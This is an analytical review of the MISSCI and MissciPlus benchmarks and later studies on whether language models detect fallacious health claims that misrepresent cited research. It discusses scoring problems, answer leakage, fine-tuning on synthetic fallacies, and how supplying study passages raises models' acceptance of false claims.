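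Two premises can make the same error in very different words. For a claim that marijuana grows brain cells, based on a study of mice, the annotators wrote that mice and humans are both mammals, so marijuana does the same in humans. A model wrote a longer premise about a synthetic compound, the hippocampus and "any cannabis-related substance". The judges decided that both make the same leap from mice to people, but the sentences share few words and neither strictly implies the other. Premises that make different errors can also share words, because most wrong premises about marijuana and brain cells will mention both.

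### Valid answers, leaked answers and simplified inputs

Some of the GPT-4 answers scored as wrong were acceptable, but the annotators had not recorded them. Judges read 60 outputs whose fallacy class had been scored as wrong, and 21 of these had an applicable premise that matched the class GPT-4 had named. If such answers count as correct, about half of GPT-4's answers were sound, instead of about 30%. This estimate depends on small samples and on judges who were members of the research team, but it is probably closer to GPT-4's real ability than P@1 is.

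More recent work supports this. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) had GPT-5 read the studies cited by claims from MissciPlus and explain what was wrong with the claims. (Hou is also an author of MISSCI.) They split its explanations into 158 units, each consisting of one fallacy with its supporting premises and evidence, and compared these with the HealthFeedback reviews. Only 19.0% of the units matched the reviewers' reasoning. The share of acceptable units rose to 81.6% when it included others judged to be grounded in the study, relevant and sufficient to reject the claim.

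The second figure may be too high, since GPT-5 was one of the three language models that rated relevance and sufficiency. The units also come only from explanations in which GPT-5 had labeled the claim incorrect. Even so, an answer key based on one fact-checker's review clearly leaves out many reasonable objections to a claim.

Leaked answers could bias the scores in the other direction. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checkers tend to pick claims that have spread widely, so the models had probably read about many of them during training, perhaps in the same reviews the annotators used. Gurevych reported in her 2025 lecture that GPT-4, when given no evidence, called 85.3% of the MISSCI claims false and none of them true. GPT-4 may have read the reviews, but ordinary medical knowledge would also be enough to reject many of the claims. Either way, it seldom needed the study to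 recognize that something was wrong.

I suspect leakage helped GPT-4 more with its premises than with the classes, because a review explains in ordinary prose why a study does not support a claim, while the annotators added the class afterwards. The problem could be worse for newer models, which may have seen the labels themselves, since the dataset has been online with them since 2024.

The inputs also made the task easier than real fact-checking, because the models received paraphrases and did not have to find the flaw in the study. Glockner and colleagues added that step in MissciPlus. Every argument in MISSCI is fallacious, so a model could not be penalized for finding fallacies in sound arguments. Glockner and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the tested models directly in the real world.

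### Training models on synthetic fallacies

MISSCI is too small for the usual way of training a model, so in October 2025 Poliakov and Shvai, of the National University of Kyiv-Mohyla Academy, had GPT-5 write more examples. They started with the 30 arguments that Glockner and colleagues had set aside for tuning. For each, they downloaded the cited study and retrieved the five passages closest in meaning to the false claim. They gave GPT-5 these passages and the real fallacies, and it wrote up to 30 new combinations of publication context, fallacious premise and class. It also wrote 15 new pairs of claims and accurate premises.

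They then used the results to train five fairly small models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small number of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. All of it ran on a laptop. The table gives accuracy and F1 for classifying the test fallacies when the premise is supplied. F1 here combines missed cases and false alarms for each class, then averages over the nine classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

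| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.531 | 0.764 | 0.377 | 0.691 |
| LLaMA 3.1 (8B) | 0.414 | 0.778 | 0.334 | 0.711 |
| LLaMA 2 (13B) | 0.326 | 0.722 | 0.218 | 0.681 |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 0.667 | 0.764 | 0.550 | 0.705 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 0.698 | 0.762 | 0.553 | 0.718 |
| GPT-4, definitions | 0.738 | – | 0.649 | – |
| GPT-4, logical forms and examples | 0.771 | – | 0.682 | – |

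The gains are large, and a control experiment suggests that the content of the synthetic examples matters. When Poliakov and Shvai replaced the contexts and premises with meaningless filler but kept the answers, Phi-4's F1 fell to 0.512, below its score without training.

The claim that small models overtook GPT-4 is less secure. Poliakov and Shvai compared their models with GPT-4's F1 of 0.649 from the definitions prompt, which is the kind of prompt they used themselves, but GPT-4 reached 0.682 with logical forms and examples. They also used test-set scores to choose the amount of synthetic data and the model that generated it, which makes their final results somewhat too favourable. This can hardly explain an improvement of 30 points or more, but it could explain a lead of one to four points over GPT-4's best result.

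It is also unclear how much the models learned about reasoning. LLaMA 2's F1 for the fallacy of exclusion rose from 0.110 to 0.954, although this is the vaguest of the nine classes. The prompt had asked GPT-5 to structure its fallacies like the real ones, so the trained models may have learned to recognise how MISSCI's annotators phrase an exclusion premise. False equivalence overlaps with ambiguity, so wording helps less in identifying it, and LLaMA 2's F1 for that class fell from 0.614 to 0.479.

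The scores before training also give some idea of how newer models handle MISSCI. Mistral Small 3.2, a 2025 model that runs on a laptop, came within four points of GPT-4's accuracy with definitions. But Poliakov and Shvai did not test whether models could write the fallacious premise, only whether they could classify the fallacy, and neither they nor Ghafoor and colleagues report P@1 or Arg@1 for argument reconstruction. In practice a model has to find the premise itself, and GPT-4's accuracy was less than half as high when it did.

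## Does showing a model the cited study help it reject the claim?

MISSCI's paraphrases state each flaw in plain words, but a person who looks up the cited study doesn't have these paraphrases. For example, the passage paraphrased as "the study used cell cultures" describes how Vincent and colleagues infected "Vero E6 cells" and added "fresh medium". It does not contain the words "cell culture". Glockner and colleagues built MissciPlus to test models on such passages. They first posted the paper in August 2024 and presented it at NAACL, a major NLP conference, in April 2025.

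### Linking the arguments to the studies

They took the 118 MISSCI arguments whose cited studies were available in full from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, and split the studies into passages. Software selected the passages most likely to match each paraphrase, and two biology students judged whether each passage contained the paraphrased information. Four arguments had no matching passage. The other 114 have 2,257 judged pairs of paraphrase and passage, which the paper calls "links" even when the students judged that the two did not match. 400 paraphrases had at least one matching passage.

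The students could link 88.6% of the accurate premises but only 72.0% of the publication contexts. Links were most often missing because the flaw was something the study did not do. For example, a fact-checker may object that a study of masks had no group without masks, but researchers asking a different question had no reason to mention this. In other cases the information was in a table or figure, or spread over several passages.

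### Finding and explaining the flaw

To use a study, a model first has to find the right passages. When GPT-4 ranked about six candidate passages per argument, its top choice was one the claim was based on in 74% of cases, compared with 36% for random order. Choosing the earliest passage was correct 48% of the time, probably because claims often draw on the beginning of a paper.

Passages that undermine the claim are harder to find, because an experiment on cells, for example, is a problem only if the claim is about people. The best system ranked passages by their similarity in meaning to the claim and put an undermining passage first in 65% of its searches through whole studies. However, Glockner and colleagues had given it a passage that the claim was based on to search with, and much of its success seems to come from passages that contain both the basis of the claim and a flaw. Its ten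 top-ranked passages exposed 61% of the fallacies, against 44% for ten random ones. Glockner and colleagues did not try GPT-4 on this search.

Even when given the correct passages, GPT-4 Turbo (a November 2023 version) did worse at argument reconstruction than it did with paraphrases. With the full prompt (definitions, logical forms and examples), its Arg@1 fell from 0.619 to 0.452, or from 52 of the 84 test arguments to 38. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell from 0.552 to 0.476, and GPT-3.5 from 0.512 to 0.361.

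These figures are not comparable with GPT-4's Arg@1 of 0.571 in the first paper, where Glockner and colleagues looked only at the first-ranked class for each gap. MissciPlus is more lenient in that a model may give five answers per argument, but stricter in that a correct answer also needs a premise that addresses the right gap. A fine-tuned Llama 3 classifies whether the premise does so, and its output matched human judgments about 80% of the time.

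The paper describes GPT-4 Turbo's decline as marginal, which is true if only the fallacy class counts. By that measure, the share of gaps it found fell from 48.6% to 45.8%, but when the premise also had to be right, the share fell from 33.2% to 22.4%. GPT-4 Turbo named suitable classes about as often as before but explained the actual flaw less often. Missing links do not explain this decline, since GPT-4 Turbo's Arg@1 on paraphrases was still 0.619 when the comparison excluded fallacies that no linked passage could reveal.

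### Verdicts with and without the study

MissciPlus pairs each false claim with text from a real study, which is the input that automated fact-checking software takes. Glockner and colleagues therefore trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on three datasets of scientific claims, separately and combined. The four models processed one passage at a time and labeled the claim as supported or refuted, and three could also label it "not enough information". A claim counted as supported if at least one passage supported it and none refuted it.

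On test data from their own datasets, the models were right 82–91% of the time. On MissciPlus, they labeled 37–56% of the false claims as supported and clearly refuted only 4.5–20%. These figures understate the problem, because a claim with both supporting and refuting passages counted as "mixed" and therefore as rejected. With the mixed cases included, the models found support in at least one passage for 66–88% of the false claims. Their labels hardly changed when a supporting passage also contained a flaw. When a passage contained only a flaw, they tended towards "not enough information", much as they did for irrelevant passages.

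Gurevych's statement that large language models tend to accept these claims is based on an experiment with models from 2023 and 2024. Glockner and colleagues first asked each model whether a claim was true to the best of its knowledge. They then gave it the relevant passages and asked whether the claim was correct "based on the study". For comparison, they did the same with 100 true health claims from two other datasets.

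| Model | False claims called true, without → with passages | False claims called false, without → with passages | True claims called true, without → with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.6% → 27.4% | 68.3% → 34.1% | 49.7% → 55.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.6% → 38.9% | 50.4% → 31.7% | 47.3% → 78.0% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 8.3% → 44.4% | 88.9% → 53.2% | 68.7% → 80.3% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.0% → 23.8% | 100.0% → 61.5% | 29.7% → 58.7% |

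Every model accepted far more false claims when given passages from the cited study. Glockner and colleagues conclude that the passages override the models' existing knowledge, and that the models fail to detect the gaps in reasoning.

The question changed along with the evidence, from "Is this true?" to "Is this correct based on the study?", and the two can have different right answers. When the study leaves a claim open, "not enough information" is a good answer to the second question, and GPT-4 gave it more often with the passages (38.5%) than without (27.8%). That increase accounts for about a third of the fall in its "false" verdicts, and it is not a clear sign that the passages misled the model. The rise in "true" verdicts is a clearer sign, since "true" is wrong under either question. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the passages from the effect of the wording without another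 run that uses the passages and the original question.

Adding the passages raised GPT-4's acceptance of false claims by 24 percentage points and of true claims by only 5. This suggests that the passages didn't simply make it readier to answer "true", which should have raised both rates about equally. The gap between its acceptance rates for true and false claims shrank from 46 points to 28. The gap also shrank for Llama 3 (from 60 points to 36) and GPT-3.5 (from 46 to 39). It grew slightly for Llama 2, which without the passages had rejected every false claim but also 69% of the true ones.

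So three of the four models became worse at telling true claims from false ones, which supports the authors' interpretation. The comparison is rough because the true claims came from other sources and had only one passage each. Leaked fact-checks may also have raised the scores models got without the study, so the scores with passages may better predict how these models would handle a new claim.

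### Fallacies in true claims

In a preliminary experiment, Glockner and colleagues asked three models to look for fallacies before accepting a claim, and allowed them to answer "No Fallacy". The models found fallacies in 85–99% of the false claims, but also in 78–99% of the true ones.

| Model | Fallacy found in false claims | Fallacy found in true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 98.8% | 99.3% |
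| Llama 3 (8B) | 87.7% | 78.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 92.3% |

Only Llama 3 flagged false claims more often than true ones. With equal numbers of each, 47% of the claims it flagged would be true. Its warnings would be nearly useless to readers and could cast doubt on sound research.

The prompt described the model as a detective on a mission, which probably contributed. A more basic difficulty is that most general claims go beyond what a single passage can establish, so a strict enough reader can find a gap in nearly any of them, as Boudry and colleagues would expect. Judging whether the gap is serious is harder. GPT-4 was not among the three models, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

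### How newer models do

In August 2026, Ghafoor and colleagues published tests of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B on the 84 test claims from MissciPlus. They tested the models with no study, with the selected passages and with the full study. They also compared a short prompt, adapted from the MissciPlus paper, with a detailed one. The detailed prompt tells the model to summarise the study, work out what the claim asserts, and list what supports the claim, what contradicts it and what the claim distorts. It also defines "incorrect" as misrepresenting or contradicting the study.

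The table gives the share of false claims that each model labeled incorrect, averaged over three runs, with the share it labeled correct in parentheses.

| Evidence and prompt | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No study | 84.9% (7.5%) | 82.1% (4.8%) | 76.6% (12.7%) |
| Passages, short prompt | 42.5% (18.7%) | 31.7% (27.8%) | 34.5% (48.8%) |
| Passages, detailed prompt | 69.0% (19.0%) | 77.0% (19.8%) | 48.0% (26.6%) |
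| Full study, short prompt | 32.5% (20.6%) | 39.7% (30.6%) | 19.8% (32.1%) |
| Full study, detailed prompt | 74.6% (15.9%) | 73.4% (23.8%) | 44.6% (38.6%) |

All three models rejected the most claims, and accepted the fewest, when they saw nothing of the study. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Ghafoor and colleagues tested in fewer settings, did the same. The pattern seen in older models therefore persists, even when the model can read the whole paper. The setting closest to the earlier GPT-4 test is the short prompt with passages, where GPT-5 accepted 18.7% of the false claims, compared with 27.4% for GPT-4. That is a difference of about seven of the 84 claims, which could be partly chance.

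The detailed prompt looks like a big improvement, since it more than doubled GPT-5's rejections with the full study. Most of the gain, however, came from claims that GPT-5 had previously labeled "not enough information". Rejections rose by 42 points, while acceptances fell by only 5. It seems that the prompt mainly changed which label GPT-5 gave to an unsupported claim. The effect on Claude Opus 4.7 was inconsistent: it accepted far fewer false claims when given passages, but somewhat more when given the full study. (The paper's text gives 44.6% as this model's best rejection rate, although its table also contains the 48.0%.)

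Ghafoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test has no true claims, so a model that always answered "incorrect" would score 100%. This matters especially for the detailed prompt, because asking what a claim has distorted or exaggerated encourages the model to find a fault. Given how the older models treated true claims, a prompt that increases rejections may also lead models to reject some sound claims.

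There appears to be no published test of models from late 2026 on these claims. Newer models may well do better, but GPT-5's modest lead over GPT-4 is a reason not to assume they will.

### Do the models reject claims for good reasons?

A model can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Ghafoor and colleagues compared all three models' explanations with the HealthFeedback reviews, one fallacy at a time, in the same way as GPT-5's. The explanations came from the runs with the full study and the detailed prompt.

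GPT-5 matched the human reasoning in 19.0% of its units, Claude Opus 4.7 in 11.9% and Qwen3-32B in 10.2%. Of the 84 claims, GPT-5 rejected 32.1% with reasoning that matched the reviewers', compared with 15.5% for Qwen3-32B and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. A match required the same fallacy class, and the three models agreed only moderately with one another about classes, so some of the mismatch probably comes from differences in labelling.

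Most of the other reasoning was acceptable too, meaning that it was grounded in the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient to reject it. The acceptable share of reasoning units was about 82% for GPT-5, 80% for Qwen3-32B and 87% for Claude Opus 4.7. The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because it covers only the minority of claims that Claude Opus 4.7 rejected.

An alternative counted only if it was grounded in the study, and this judgement depended heavily on one author, who compared answers drawn from the explanation with answers drawn from the study, then rechecked every apparent failure knowing which model had written it. The second check raised the grounded share of Qwen3-32B's units from 49.6% to 81.1%, and GPT-5's from 62.7% to 74.7%. The first check may have been too strict, as the paper argues, but the result would be more convincing with a second annotator who did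 not know which model had written each answer.

Ghafoor and colleagues also tested the models on ten false claims from 2025 and 2026, to see whether they had just memorised old fact-checks. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 70% of the claims, and Qwen3-32B rejected 80%. GPT-5's reasoning matched the human reviewers' in 64.7% of cases, far more than on the older claims. If it had relied on memorisation, we would expect a lower match on the new claims, but ten claims are too few to be conclusive.

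### Trust in documents and in authority

Other research suggests that models defer to documents more generally. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, January 2026) took 203 medical questions with reports of real clinical trials and replaced the treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The nine models tested, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly accepted the altered trials, even when the "treatment" was heroin or a bowling ball. For every model, a prompt that urged scepticism raised the share of "uncertain" answers by an average of less than 13 percentage points.

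Mo and colleagues also tried a remedy that would suit MissciPlus, where models do better without the study. They had two small models answer from memory, then showed them their answers alongside the evidence. This made the models slightly more uncertain, but they still tended to follow the evidence. However, the trials were falsified, so a model that accepted them was reasoning correctly from false information, whereas a claim that misrepresents a publication draws a wrong conclusion from genuine information. The results therefore support the idea that a document can override a model's prior knowledge, but provide little evidence about whether a model can spot a reasoning gap.

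The LoFa benchmark, from July 2026, tests openly stated fallacies without any cited study. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) selected factual questions that a model answered correctly and for which it did not accept a false claim presented without an argument. They then presented up to three fallacious arguments for the wrong answer. They tested older models, such as GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and queried GPT-4 between May and July 2025.

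An appeal to authority is the closest thing in LoFa to citing a scientific paper. Of the ten fallacies, GPT-4 was weakest against this one on all four question sets, resisting it in 39.2% of cases on one set and 71–79% on the others. When Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step on the set where it did worst, it resisted the other nine fallacies better, but its resistance to appeals to authority fell slightly, to 37.3%.
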